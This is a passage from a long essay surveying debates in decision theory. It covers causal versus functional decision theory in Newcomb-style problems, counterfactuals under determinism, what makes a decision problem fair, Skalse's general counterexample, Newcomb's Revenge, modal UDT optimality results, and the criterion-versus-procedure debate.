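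For Suzie, the first step discards the cases where she takes Bet 1 and P is true, and where she takes Bet 2 and P is false. P is then false with probability 1 if she takes Bet 1, which is worth −$1, and true with probability 1 if she takes Bet 2, which is worth $1. The same step removes Simone's chance of a car, so accepting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0.

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the theory discards no outcomes, because someone who believes in determinism knows that the laws and the past rule out one of the two acts, but not which one. Two-boxing therefore keeps its $1,000 lead. An override comparison could use the same filter and ignore any outcome that the agent already knew was ruled out. The result would change if the predictor were known to calculate every choice infallibly from the laws and the past. Any mismatch between prediction and choice would then break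 a law, which leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is EDT under another name, because they discard outcomes based on what the agent knows about the laws, not because an act is bad news. The harder question is how much the agent must know. Suppose Suzie is only 99% certain that P and its negation determine her choice as Billy says. If only certainty counts, the theory discards nothing and recommends Bet 1 again, although people in her position who take it lose 89 cents on average and those who take Bet 2 gain 89 cents. A threshold below certainty would avoid this, but a slight loss of confidence at the threshold would reverse the advice. Sandgren and Williamson also consider making knowledge the standard, and leave open which standard is right.

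### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Dorr thinks we should hold the laws fixed. He imagines Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law against Nancy, who thinks it has exceptions. If any change in what happened would have required a miracle, then if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Nancy would have been right and Frank's whole career would have been a mistake. Frank could also console himself for any foolish act with the thought that his career would have been wasted if he had refrained.

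On Dorr's view, the past would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the glass arrived. Lewis doubted that such worlds exist, because small differences tend to grow quickly into large ones. Dorr takes this sensitivity of physical systems as a reason to expect such worlds. Histories almost indistinguishable from ours up to noon can lead to very different events a second later, so we should expect some of them to include the glass of water.

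This version of "only the act changes" needs no miracle, and in an ordinary Newcomb problem it still favours two-boxing by $1,000. Friday's deposit is a large-scale fact, so it stays the same even though some atoms are in different positions. But Suzie's bet depends on the exact state of the world 10 million years ago. If she had taken the other bet, that state would have been slightly different, and so P would have had a different truth value. Bet 2 is therefore better by $2. The same reasoning recommends one-boxing in Elga's second problem. Elga suggests that a defender of this approach could dismiss the result, since hardly anybody cares about the exact state of the world in 1900 in the way the problem requires.

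Williamson and Sandgren object that the same problem now arises for the past instead of the laws. Suppose the scientist must endorse or deny a precise claim about an earlier state of the universe, is 99% confident of it, and is certain of determinism. If the claim is true and the scientist endorses it, then a denial would also have been correct, because the past would have been different. So CDT again permits the scientist to bet against something almost certain. Calling the case far-fetched is a weak reply from anyone who takes Newcomb's problem seriously, since that problem is far-fetched too.

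Dorr's approach has another surprising consequence. Suppose the universe began perfectly mirror-symmetric and its deterministic laws preserve the symmetry. Dorr is inclined to hold the initial symmetry fixed along with the laws, because it is such a simple fact about the past. Then if you had acted differently, your mirror twin would have too, even though neither of you affects the other. In a prisoner's dilemma between the twins, a theory using these counterfactuals would recommend cooperating, while one using Lewis's miracles would recommend defecting.

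### Keeping both

The remaining claim in Dorr's puzzle is that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. Gallow rejects this claim in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. On Gallow's view, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. But we cannot infer from these two claims together that you would have made your actual choice.

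Gallow derives this from the rule that the variables in a correct causal model must be able to take any combination of values. A model can include your act and whether a miracle occurs, or your act and the initial conditions. In each, your act doesn't influence the other variable, so that variable stays fixed when we change the act. A model can't include all three, because the actual initial conditions without a miracle would leave only one possible act.

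Williamson and Sandgren consider a bolder way of holding both the past and the laws fixed. They allow "impossible worlds", which are descriptions that contain a contradiction. They count a world with our past, our laws and a different act as closer to ours than any world with a miracle. They confine the contradiction to the moment of choice, so the rest of the world is as orderly as possible.

Gallow tests theories with a pair of bets on a proposition the agent is certain of. The safe bet pays $10 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The contrary bet pays $1 if it is true and $11 if it is false. The safe bet looks obviously right, but if the proposition is that no miracle ever occurs, the contrary bet comes out $1 better on Lewis's counterfactuals. Someone who takes the safe bet gets $10 but would have got $11 from the contrary bet, and someone who takes the contrary bet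 gets $1 but would have got nothing from the safe bet.

| What stays fixed when the act changes | Bet on there being no miracles | Bet on the initial conditions | Bet on both being as the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past (Lewis) | Contrary | Safe | Contrary |
| The laws (Dorr) | Safe | Contrary | Contrary |
| Each separately (Gallow) | Safe | Safe | No verdict |
| Both together (impossible worlds) | Safe | Safe | Safe |

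Gallow does not regard the missing verdict as a counterexample to CDT, because it is unclear whether the combined proposition is outside the agent's control. Two things can each be outside your control while their combination is not. For example, if you have a coin that you don't toss, you can't make it land heads and you can't make it land tails, but you could make it land one way or the other by tossing it. Still, the agent in the third bet is certain of the proposition, and everyone in that position who takes the safe bet gets $10, while everyone who takes the contrary bet gets $1.

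Williamson and Sandgren quote doubts that Schwarz raised about this approach in a 2014 blog post, after suggesting something similar himself. Schwarz asked what utility an act's outcome has if it contains a contradiction. He also asked how to value an outcome that includes the same past and the same laws, but not the two together, for someone who cares about the combination. Gallow's missing verdict is an instance of the second problem. Using impossible worlds gives a verdict, but it also means counting Suzie's $10 prize again, because these worlds include one where P is true and she takes Bet 1. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine impossible worlds with the selective theory, which excludes that prize.

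### Probabilities that change with the prizes

Elga's proof assumes that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco argues in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that the probabilities may start out the same but can differ by the time the agent acts. Learning what the prizes are can make the agent more confident that it will choose a particular act, and so change what it thinks a predictor forecast.

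In one of Fusco's examples, you live in Hoboken and are 75% confident of staying there tonight instead of taking a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that you would go. Staying is worth 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. As you become surer of staying, staying looks even better. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if he forecast that you would stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever he forecast, so going is $5 better. An agent who begins 75% confident of staying can therefore end up sure of staying in the first problem and sure of going in the second.

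Fusco treats deterministic laws as another predictor. When the bet is on the laws, you become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that the laws predicted it. When the prize depends on what was true in 1900, you become confident that you will keep your hand down. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but by the time you act, you have a different set in each case. If someone makes both offers at once, the payoffs add, and keeping your hand down no longer dominates unless the small Newcomb prize is worth more than being right about the laws.

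The reply exposes a real assumption, but it doesn't fully escape the proof, which applies to any set of probabilities. Fusco says that two-boxing is better in the second problem whatever your probabilities are. If so, it is also better by the probabilities you have after deciding to endorse the laws, and the proof implies that endorsing can't be strictly better than denying by those probabilities. At best the two are tied, as they were for the scientist who was about to endorse L and would also have been right to deny it. Fusco's theory might permit you to endorse well-supported laws, but it wouldn't imply that you should, which was Elga's first premise.

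### Whether these are choices at all

Joyce responds by excluding these cases. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, the states "rain" and "no rain" each leave both options open, whereas each of Suzie's states allows only one act. Joyce holds that someone who reasons with such states is trying to find out what will happen, not choosing, and that Suzie does not face a genuine Newcomb problem. If she could not have done otherwise, she could not have done better, so the override would not apply to her and its $9 preference for Bet 1 would not count against it.

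Sandgren and Williamson object that agents in such cases still need advice, and the right advice depends on what they believe. In one variation, A2 is possible only in a state where it pays $100, while A1 is possible in two other states and loses $100 in one and pays $200 in the other. Barbara is practically certain that she is in the state where A1 loses $100, and Ian is practically certain that he is in the state where it pays $200. It seems that Barbara should take A2 and Ian should take A1, yet on Joyce's view neither can get advice from decision theory.

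They also describe a case that Joyce can't exclude so easily, because every state leaves two acts open. The dashes mark the combinations the laws rule out, and the brackets show the payoffs CDT would still assign to them.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | — ($100) | $0 | $0 |
| A2 | $10 | — ($0) | $10 |
| A3 | $10 | $10 | — ($0) |

If the three states are equally probable, CDT assigns A1 a value of about $33 and each of the others less than $7. But A1 can never pay anything, because nobody takes it in the only state where it would pay. The selective theory assigns A1 a value of $0 and each of the others $10. A miracle that made someone in the first state take A1 would raise their payoff from $10 to $100, so an override comparison can still favour an act that has never earned anyone anything, even when the agent has a real choice.

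## Which decision problems count, and whether any theory can win them all

People who agree on how to score a decision theory can still disagree about which decision problems to score it on. In the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is correct. FDT's adherents would do terribly under such a government. A reader on LessWrong answered that a similar case can be built against any theory, as Gerdes's demons show. Such cases give no reason to prefer one theory to another, so most people who compare theories by their results want to exclude them. They need a rule that excludes these cases but keeps Newcomb's problem.

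### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. The torturing government fails this test because it responds to people's opinions about decision theory. So does a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because she rewards behaviour in a different problem. Newcomb's problem passes because the predictor responds to whether the agent will take one box and ignores the reason. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every possible problem, but they report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

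Greene draws the line differently, by whether the conditions for reward and punishment make essential reference to the theory the agent uses. A problem is *theory-intensional* if they do and *theory-extensional* if they don't. Greene compares a demon who kills people who follow CDT to someone who poisons all and only the patients receiving a flu treatment. The treatment would then do worse than a placebo, but this wouldn't show that it fails against flu. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional, because a reliable predictor is just one who will probably predict one-boxing when the agent is going to one-box.

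The two definitions classify the mind reader differently. Her rule mentions an act but no theory, so she is allowed under Greene's definition but not under Yudkowsky and Soares's. In a comment on jaek's *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (2019), the LessWrong user Vaniver called the boundary between fair and unfair problems one of his biggest open questions in decision theory.

Both definitions require agents to have accurate beliefs. Without this requirement, a bad theory can win by luck. Suppose you believe that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing, and a theory that always does the opposite of CDT gets $10. The discussion of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post that defends FDT against Bentham's Bulldog, calls this theory "Bad Decision Theory".

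The requirement is not entirely neutral, because the same belief can be accurate in a population that follows one theory and false in a population that follows another. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone followed EDT in the smoking lesion case, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that leads EDT to advise against smoking would disappear. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same case to argue that EDT's followers get more utility on average than FDT's, because they smoke less and so are healthier. But abstaining doesn't remove anyone's lesion, so EDT's followers would be healthier only if people without the lesion were more likely to adopt EDT.

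### Is Newcomb's problem unfair to CDT?

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that Newcomb's problem is as unfair as the cases its defenders want to exclude, since the money in a box depends on the agent's judgement about a decision problem. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues more specifically that the predictor punishes people for choosing the act with the most useful effects, which is what it means to follow CDT.

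We can test the charge that Newcomb's predictor punishes causal reasoning by changing the problem so that CDT recommends taking only the opaque box. In the new version, the clear box contains a bill for $1,000, which anyone who takes that box must pay. Taking both boxes is now $1,000 worse than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains. A predictor who punished causal reasoning would leave the opaque box empty for CDT's followers even though they would take only that box. Newcomb's predictor would fill it, and they would collect the million. So the predictor punishes two-boxing, and CDT's followers suffer only when CDT recommends it.

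A causal theorist can drop the charge of discrimination and argue instead, as Joyce does, that one-boxers and two-boxers have different options. Newcomb's problem is then unfair if fairness requires that everyone have the same options. It is fair under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the predictor applies the same rule to everyone. Neither side can refute the other by appealing to its own definition, but there is a problem that is fair under both definitions and still defeats whichever theory one chooses.

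### A losing problem for every theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, starts with any decision theory X that is supposed to do at least as well as every other theory in all fair problems. An agent may take a clear box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this problem and contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it. The agent knows all this.

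Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act. This leaves three cases, and a rival theory Y does better in each.

| What X permits | Opaque box | Followers of X get | Y recommends | Followers of Y get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | The opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | The clear box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | The clear box | $1,000 |

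In the third case, X might also permit leaving the choice to chance. A follower who takes the opaque box with probability *p* averages 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is less than $1,000 unless *p* is zero. Some followers of X may do as well as followers of Y, but following X doesn't guarantee it.

Whoever sets up the boxes has to work out what X recommends, but doesn't need to know anything about the agent. The boxes have the same contents for a follower of X, a follower of Y and a person who has never heard of decision theory, so the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, as Yudkowsky and Soares require. Everyone also has the same options, so causal theorists can't explain the loss by saying that the agent was offered less, as they do for two-boxers. And since nobody predicts the agent's choice, it makes no difference whether people are predictable.

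In the version aimed at FDT, the opaque box would be empty if FDT permitted taking it, so an FDT agent reasons that its function should output "clear box" and takes the $1,000. It does this even though it can work out that the opaque box therefore contains $2,000. A CDT agent can work this out too, and takes the $2,000. In the version aimed at CDT, an agent who knows which box CDT recommends will see that the other box contains more money. CDT then has the same instability as in Death in Damascus, and needs an extra rule before it can recommend anything.

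Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty. They imagine a game in which players lose if they make the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. An FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT or EDT agent may win. They think the FDT agent's result should be compared with that of a CDT agent in a game built around a copy of a CDT agent. But they have no general method for translating a problem aimed at one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

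Skalse considers whether agents who follow X and Y face the same problem at all, and distinguishes three senses in which they might:

- *Physical equivalence.* The situations have the same possible states and acts, and the acts have the same consequences and utilities.
- *Experiential equivalence.* The agents observe the same things before they choose.
- *Epistemic equivalence.* The agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

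The followers of X and Y are in the same situation in the first two senses. But if they know which theory they follow, they differ in the third, because they have different expectations about what they will do and what an act would reveal about the box. Someone who requires epistemic equivalence can therefore deny that Y has beaten X at the same problem. That requirement also rules out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where committed one-boxers and two-boxers have different beliefs about the box.

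Another response is that X is right to recommend the clear box even though Y's followers get more. X's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the clear box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one, so $1,000 is the most they could have got by following X. Skalse finds this plausible but notes an odd consequence. Y's followers are surely not making a mistake when they take the $2,000, so the rational choice would depend on which theory an agent already follows. He suspects that this response again amounts to saying that X's followers and Y's followers face different problems.

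An earlier LessWrong post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, raised the same difficulty for timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. In one of its cases, the predictor simulates a TDT agent instead of the actual player, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. TDT agents therefore take one box and get $1,000,000, while any other agent can take both and get $1,001,000. The post asks whether there is any sense in which this problem is unfair and Newcomb's isn't.

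Choosing at random doesn't help X's followers. In another version there are ten boxes, and the prize goes into the one they are least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. X's followers can't win more than one time in ten, while someone who calculates X's probabilities can win every time. The extra calculation explains this person's success, so winning may not show that they have a better theory. But giving X's followers the extra information doesn't solve the problem, because someone can build a new case around what X recommends to people who have that information.

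So if fair problems are those in which the same act always earns the same reward, no theory does best in all of them. Greene suspected that this was true of theory-extensional problems. One theory may still be worse than another, because it loses far more often or loses larger amounts.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Counting losses requires some idea of how common different problems are. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz asks whether we should all resolve now to take one box, in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor. He argues that the resolution could also make a difference outside Newcomb problems, and leave us worse off, as in a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to detect what you would do in Newcomb's problem. She has left the opaque box empty if you would take one box there, and put a million dollars in it if you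 would take both.

Everyone should take both boxes when facing the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. If she never makes a mistake, people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. One-boxers therefore end up $1,000,000 behind, which is more than the $999,000 they gain over two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, so someone who expects to face each problem once is $1,000 better off as a two-boxer. Schwarz thinks neither case is more far-fetched than the other, and that we can't say which disposition is better without more information about the world.

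A commenter replied that vengeful demons are rare, while people constantly decide how far to trust others by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem. Schwarz answered that the resemblance may depend on assuming that people care only about things like money, not about their integrity or reputation.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against FDT with a similar case, in which a single box contains a million dollars for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing for people who would one-box. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* responds with a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, which rewards people who would one-box. It then suggests giving every problem a weight and adding up each theory's weighted winnings.

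| Problem | FDT gets | CDT gets | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A demon pays CDT's followers | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| A demon pays FDT's followers | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

If Revenge and Apology have equal weights, they cancel. So do the two demons. Only Newcomb's problem is left, and FDT wins.

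The result depends on the equal weights, and the only argument for them is that the payoffs are symmetrical. Symmetrical payoffs don't make two problems equally common. If the weights are 0.2 for Newcomb's problem, 0.4 for Revenge, 0.1 for Apology and 0.15 for each demon, FDT's total lead is 0.2 × 999,000 − 0.4 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = −$100,200, so CDT wins. Schwarz would also object to the pairing, since he regards Revenge as the counterpart of Newcomb's problem itself.

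FDT's defenders have a better argument that doesn't need equal weights for the unfair cases. If a predictor fills the opaque box for people who will take both boxes *in the problem they are facing*, FDT recommends taking both, as CDT does, and followers of both theories get $1,001,000. So FDT's followers get more than CDT's when a predictor rewards one-boxing in the problem at hand, and the same amount when it rewards two-boxing. This is a real advantage for FDT, but it matters only to someone who accepts that theories should be compared by their followers' winnings.

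Weights could also come from experience. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that commitment is the most common practical issue on which the theories differ, as when an employer hires only people who seem unlikely to slack off. If that is right, experience favours one-boxing dispositions and the symmetry argument isn't needed. But a commenter doubts that these cases support FDT's own reasoning. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker reads the agent's face, and may learn from it what the agent expects to do without computing anything like the agent's decision function.

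### What a simulated agent may know

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also denies that FDT really loses in Newcomb's Revenge. It assumes that the demon predicts by simulation and that agents know in advance which simulations exist. An FDT agent then makes two choices, one as the real player facing the demon and one as a simulated player who seems to be facing Newcomb's problem.

| Real player takes | Simulated player takes | Real player's winnings |
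|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

An agent who knows all this takes both boxes in both roles and gets the largest prize. FDT loses only if the simulated player mistakenly believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb problem, which violates the requirement of accurate beliefs.

A reader objected that a simulation that knows it is a simulation is useless for predicting what the agent would do in a real Newcomb problem. The post's author replied that neither player knows which one it is, but both have accurate probabilities. The author's example combines a small Newcomb problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a large Revenge problem, with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. The large problem depends on what the agent does in the small one. One-boxing in the small problem gains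 $999, but two-boxing there gains a billion dollars in the large one. If the agent cares about its winnings in both, even a one in 900,000 chance that the choice concerns the large problem makes FDT recommend two-boxing.

This answers the charge that FDT loses in Newcomb's Revenge, but it makes FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depend on which other problems the agent might be facing. It also weakens the table of weighted scores, where CDT gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Another commenter noted that a CDT agent who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, and wants the real player to be rich. One-boxing then has an expected advantage of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so CDT also recommends taking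 one box.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects this uncertainty, since we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and the real player knows that they are. A LessWrong reader answered that if the players can notice this difference and it affects their choices, the simulation is no longer a good predictor. The dispute doesn't arise if the demon predicts without simulation. Schwarz's demon only has to detect a disposition, which she might do by examining the agent's brain. Nobody is then deceived, and one-boxers still find an empty box.

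Defenders of FDT could exclude this demon because she responds to what the agent would do in another situation. But *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, points out that transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker also need a predictor who knows what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. Excluding all such predictors would remove the problems in which FDT does better than both CDT and EDT.

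Yudkowsky and Soares can say that arriving in the city belongs to the same problem as being stranded in the desert, while Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge are separate. But this answer depends on how we divide up problems. If a fair coin determines which predictor you meet, Newcomb's Revenge becomes one branch of a larger problem that meets their definition. A policy of one-boxing with Newcomb's predictor and two-boxing with the demon in Newcomb's Revenge averages $500,500, while a policy of always two-boxing averages $501,000. An FDT agent who knows about the coin therefore always takes both boxes, and does as well as a CDT agent.

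### What mathematicians can prove

Some of these claims have exact versions in provability logic, which studies what a formal system such as arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. In these versions, the agent and its environment are both computer programs. The environment can run the agent's program, but the agent can learn about the environment only by proving things about it. A decision problem is *extensional* if any two agents that choose the same act get the same outcome, which is a formal counterpart of fairness. Newcomb's problem is extensional if the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent's program.

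For every decision theory in this framework, there is a provably extensional problem in which it does worse than a simple rival. The environment computes what the theory would choose in that problem, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that makes the same choice and the best outcome to any agent that chooses differently. This confirms that, for agents of this kind, no theory can win every fair problem.

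There is also a positive theorem, about modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory. Modal UDT uses the proof search that Soares and Fallenstein describe, which tries the best outcome first. The theorem states that for every provably extensional problem, there is a finite set of true axioms that, added to ordinary arithmetic, lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. The proof has three steps:

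1. In an extensional problem, each act has a definite outcome. Add axioms that state these outcomes.
2. The search can't find a proof that some act leads to an outcome better than any agent can get. The agent would perform that act, and since the axioms are true, it would get the impossible outcome.
3. The search therefore continues until it reaches the best outcome that is possible. The new axioms prove that a certain act leads to it, and the agent performs that act.

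*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces the special axioms for each problem with a single, strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic.

The two theorems are compatible because the positive one lets us choose the axioms after seeing the problem. Once we fix the axioms, there is a problem in which that version of modal UDT loses. The positive theorem also doesn't extend to environments that predict an agent by proving things about its program instead of running it. For at least one pair of such problems, no theory in this framework can do best in both.

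As *Third-person counterfactuals* observes, the optimality theorem is about whether another agent would have done better, not whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the whole proof and still recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

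## Whether one of the questions is the right one

A causal decision theorist can agree that one-boxers end up richer, that a one-boxing disposition is worth acquiring before the prediction, and that a programmer should write one-boxing code. They will still advise someone already facing the boxes to take both. Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions, and both are right. Or perhaps only one of the questions matters, or nothing makes one answer better than another.

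### Criteria and procedures

A criterion states what makes a choice right. A procedure is a method for choosing, and we can judge it by what happens when people use it. For example, "The right road is the one that gets you home soonest" is a criterion, while "Take the main road unless the radio reports a jam" is a procedure. The procedure may be good even though it sometimes sends drivers the slower way. Someone who tried to apply the criterion directly, by investigating every road before setting off, might get home later than someone who followed the procedure.

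Ben Garfinkel, a researcher sympathetic to CDT, used this distinction in an online exchange with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. Garfinkel thinks philosophers who defend CDT are usually defending a criterion, under which a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. He thinks people who work on AI more often use "CDT" to mean a procedure that always outputs the act this criterion approves.

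Someone can accept CDT's criterion for rational choice without accepting CDT as a decision procedure. The criterion favours adopting a one-boxing procedure before the predictor's reading, just as it favours writing one-boxing code. A believer in CDT therefore need not apply it to every choice, or build an agent that does.

### Theories that advise against themselves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) developed this kind of position for the self-interest theory, which gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. The theory is *indirectly self-defeating* for people who achieve this aim less well because they try to achieve it. Parfit sets aside people who merely try badly, such as a thief who keeps getting caught. He focuses on people who never do what they believe will be worse for them, and for whom this disposition is itself bad.

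The original version of Parfit's hitchhiker is such a case. The stranded man knows he won't pay once he is home, and he can't escape by deciding to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and she works until she collapses and becomes depressed. Suppose her life is worth 60 to her as it is, and would be worth 70 if she stopped before she collapsed. She would do that only if she cared much less about her books, but then her work would bore her and her life would be worth 30. Kate accepts the self-interest theory, so she regards each bout of overwork as irrational, but she also thinks it would be irrational to lose the desire that causes it.

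Parfit denies that the theory condemns itself in these cases. The theory recommends that Kate keep her desire and that the stranded man become trustworthy if he can. If a doctor advises a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient stays and dies, the death doesn't show that the advice was bad.

Parfit then imagines that people could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises at a cost to themselves. They might have to pay hypnotists to give them this belief and make them forget how they got it. The self-interest theory would then recommend that everyone stop believing the theory, which would make it *self-effacing*. Parfit argues that it could still be true, because people who followed its advice would have better lives, which is all it gives them reason to seek. He sees no reason to assume that the truth about rationality is less convoluted than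 this, though we might hope it is.

Causal decision theorists can say the same about their own theory. It aims at good outcomes, and believing in CDT need not be one of them. This reply also narrows the disagreement. Parfit points out that the self-interest theory and Gauthier's revision of it recommend acquiring the same dispositions and differ only over whether the resulting acts are rational.

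Lewis and Gauthier disagreed about nuclear deterrence in the same way. Both accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention might prevent an attack. Lewis thought retaliating would still be irrational if deterrence failed. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that deterrence requires only the intention, since nobody retaliates if it works. One-boxing is harder to separate from its policy, because an agent whose policy succeeds does leave the $1,000 behind. On Parfit's view, losing the money could still be an unwelcome side effect of a good policy, like Kate's exhaustion.

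### Whether success is the only test

Bensinger thinks this defence gives up too much. Like Greene, he judges decision theories by how well their followers do. He argues that anyone who values anything more than their method of making decisions should use the method that gets them more of what they value. If CDT's followers would do better by abandoning it, he sees little sense in still calling its recommendations rational. Praising CDT might also make it harder to follow CDT's own advice to switch.

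CDT recommends switching to a procedure nicknamed "son-of-CDT", which one-boxes only if the predictor reads the agent after the switch. Bensinger considers this the worst of both worlds. It earns less than FDT and also lacks the feature that attracted people to CDT, because its users will sometimes leave behind money they can see in front of them.

He adds an example about voting, in which a woman adopts son-of-CDT at 20. She will coordinate her vote with friends if they came to think alike during a summer after that birthday, but not if they think alike because they grew up together. Garfinkel doubts that she would coordinate in either case, since changing her own procedure doesn't change how her friends vote. He seems right, unless her friends can tell how she makes decisions and respond to it. But the arbitrary cut-off remains in Newcomb's problem, where moving the predictor's reading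 by one day can reverse her choice.

Garfinkel set out what the argument from success needs in order to refute CDT as a criterion:

1. Over their lives, agents who use CDT as a procedure get less than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure gets them the most.
3. So agents should not use CDT as a procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as their procedure, the theory is not the correct criterion.
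5. So CDT is not the correct criterion.

A believer in CDT can accept the first three steps. Parfit denies the fourth, which Garfinkel calls "No Self-Effacement". Garfinkel compares CDT with utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good. People who constantly calculate consequences may produce less good than people who follow simpler rules, but philosophers don't usually treat this as a refutation of utilitarianism.

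Garfinkel finds another principle more convincing, "Don't Make Things Worse", under which a decision is not rational if it would definitely make things worse. It closely resembles MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. The transparent boxes show why it conflicts with No Self-Effacement. Someone who can see the million and leaves the $1,000 definitely ends up $1,000 worse off, so this choice is irrational under Don't Make Things Worse. But people whose procedure is to leave the $1,000 do far better on average. If agents should use the more profitable procedure, then a criterion that satisfies Don't Make Things Worse will sometimes classify that procedure's recommendations as irrational.

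Garfinkel tests his preference on a version of the bomb case in which the box holds a bomb but would have held a million dollars if the predictor had foreseen that you would open it. You lose nothing by walking away. Garfinkel finds it deeply irrational to open the box. He also thinks it could have been rational, before the prediction, to take a pill that would make you open the box whatever was in it. Like Parfit, he sees nothing odd in rationally committing yourself to a future irrational act.

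Bensinger replies that a general policy of never making things worse leads to worse outcomes. He suspects that two-boxing is attractive because people imagine themselves standing outside the chain of causes. The predictor foresees even a last-minute change of mind, though it feels like getting away with something. Garfinkel worries that this reasoning would undermine every claim about what someone should have done, including the claim that a two-boxer should have taken one box. Bensinger answers that a choice is still a choice even if something determined it. He objects instead that the case for two-boxing relies on outcomes that an infallible predictor rules out, such as taking both boxes and getting $1,001,000. This objection is weaker against the standard predictor, who is sometimes wrong.

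Another participant questioned whether the intuition behind Don't Make Things Worse is about single acts. "A rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds about as obvious. But if a rational person is someone who uses the best procedure, that version is false, because such a person will leave the $1,000. So the intuition may support CDT less than it seems to. Garfinkel says that his intuition is much stronger for acts than for policies.

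Neither side can settle the matter by pointing out that its theory gets more utility. Garfinkel notes that son-of-CDT is, by definition, the procedure whose adoption would cause the greatest expected gain. It does worse than FDT only on a measure that counts more than the effects of adopting it. Bensinger would use actual average winnings, because the theories disagree about what "expected" means. But to take an average, we also have to decide which people and situations to include, and that was already in dispute in the cases of the blackmailer and the baseball bets.

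Bensinger also asks what could make Don't Make Things Worse correct. If two people disagree about how many protons a carbon atom has, they can examine carbon, and if they disagree about whether pawns can move backwards, they can consult the rules of chess. If the principle is supposed to be correct because it helps people get what they want, Bensinger thinks it is false. If people value obeying it for its own sake, he doubts that they value it enough to outweigh everything else they would lose. This challenges Garfinkel, but the view that success is the only test also needs a defence. The fact that people want good outcomes doesn't show whether a right choice is one that brings them about or one that belongs to a procedure that does.

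Since no criterion can satisfy both principles, the participant who questioned the intuition suggested that there may be no correct criterion. Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system based on rankings can satisfy a certain set of reasonable conditions, might be a precedent. Garfinkel replied that we can often stop believing that something has a property without ceasing to believe in the thing itself. For example, someone who decides that evil is incompatible with an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good God may stop believing that God is perfectly good but still believe in God. He granted, though, that there might be no correct criterion, in which case much of the academic literature would concern a question that has no answer.

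### Whether there is a fact to find

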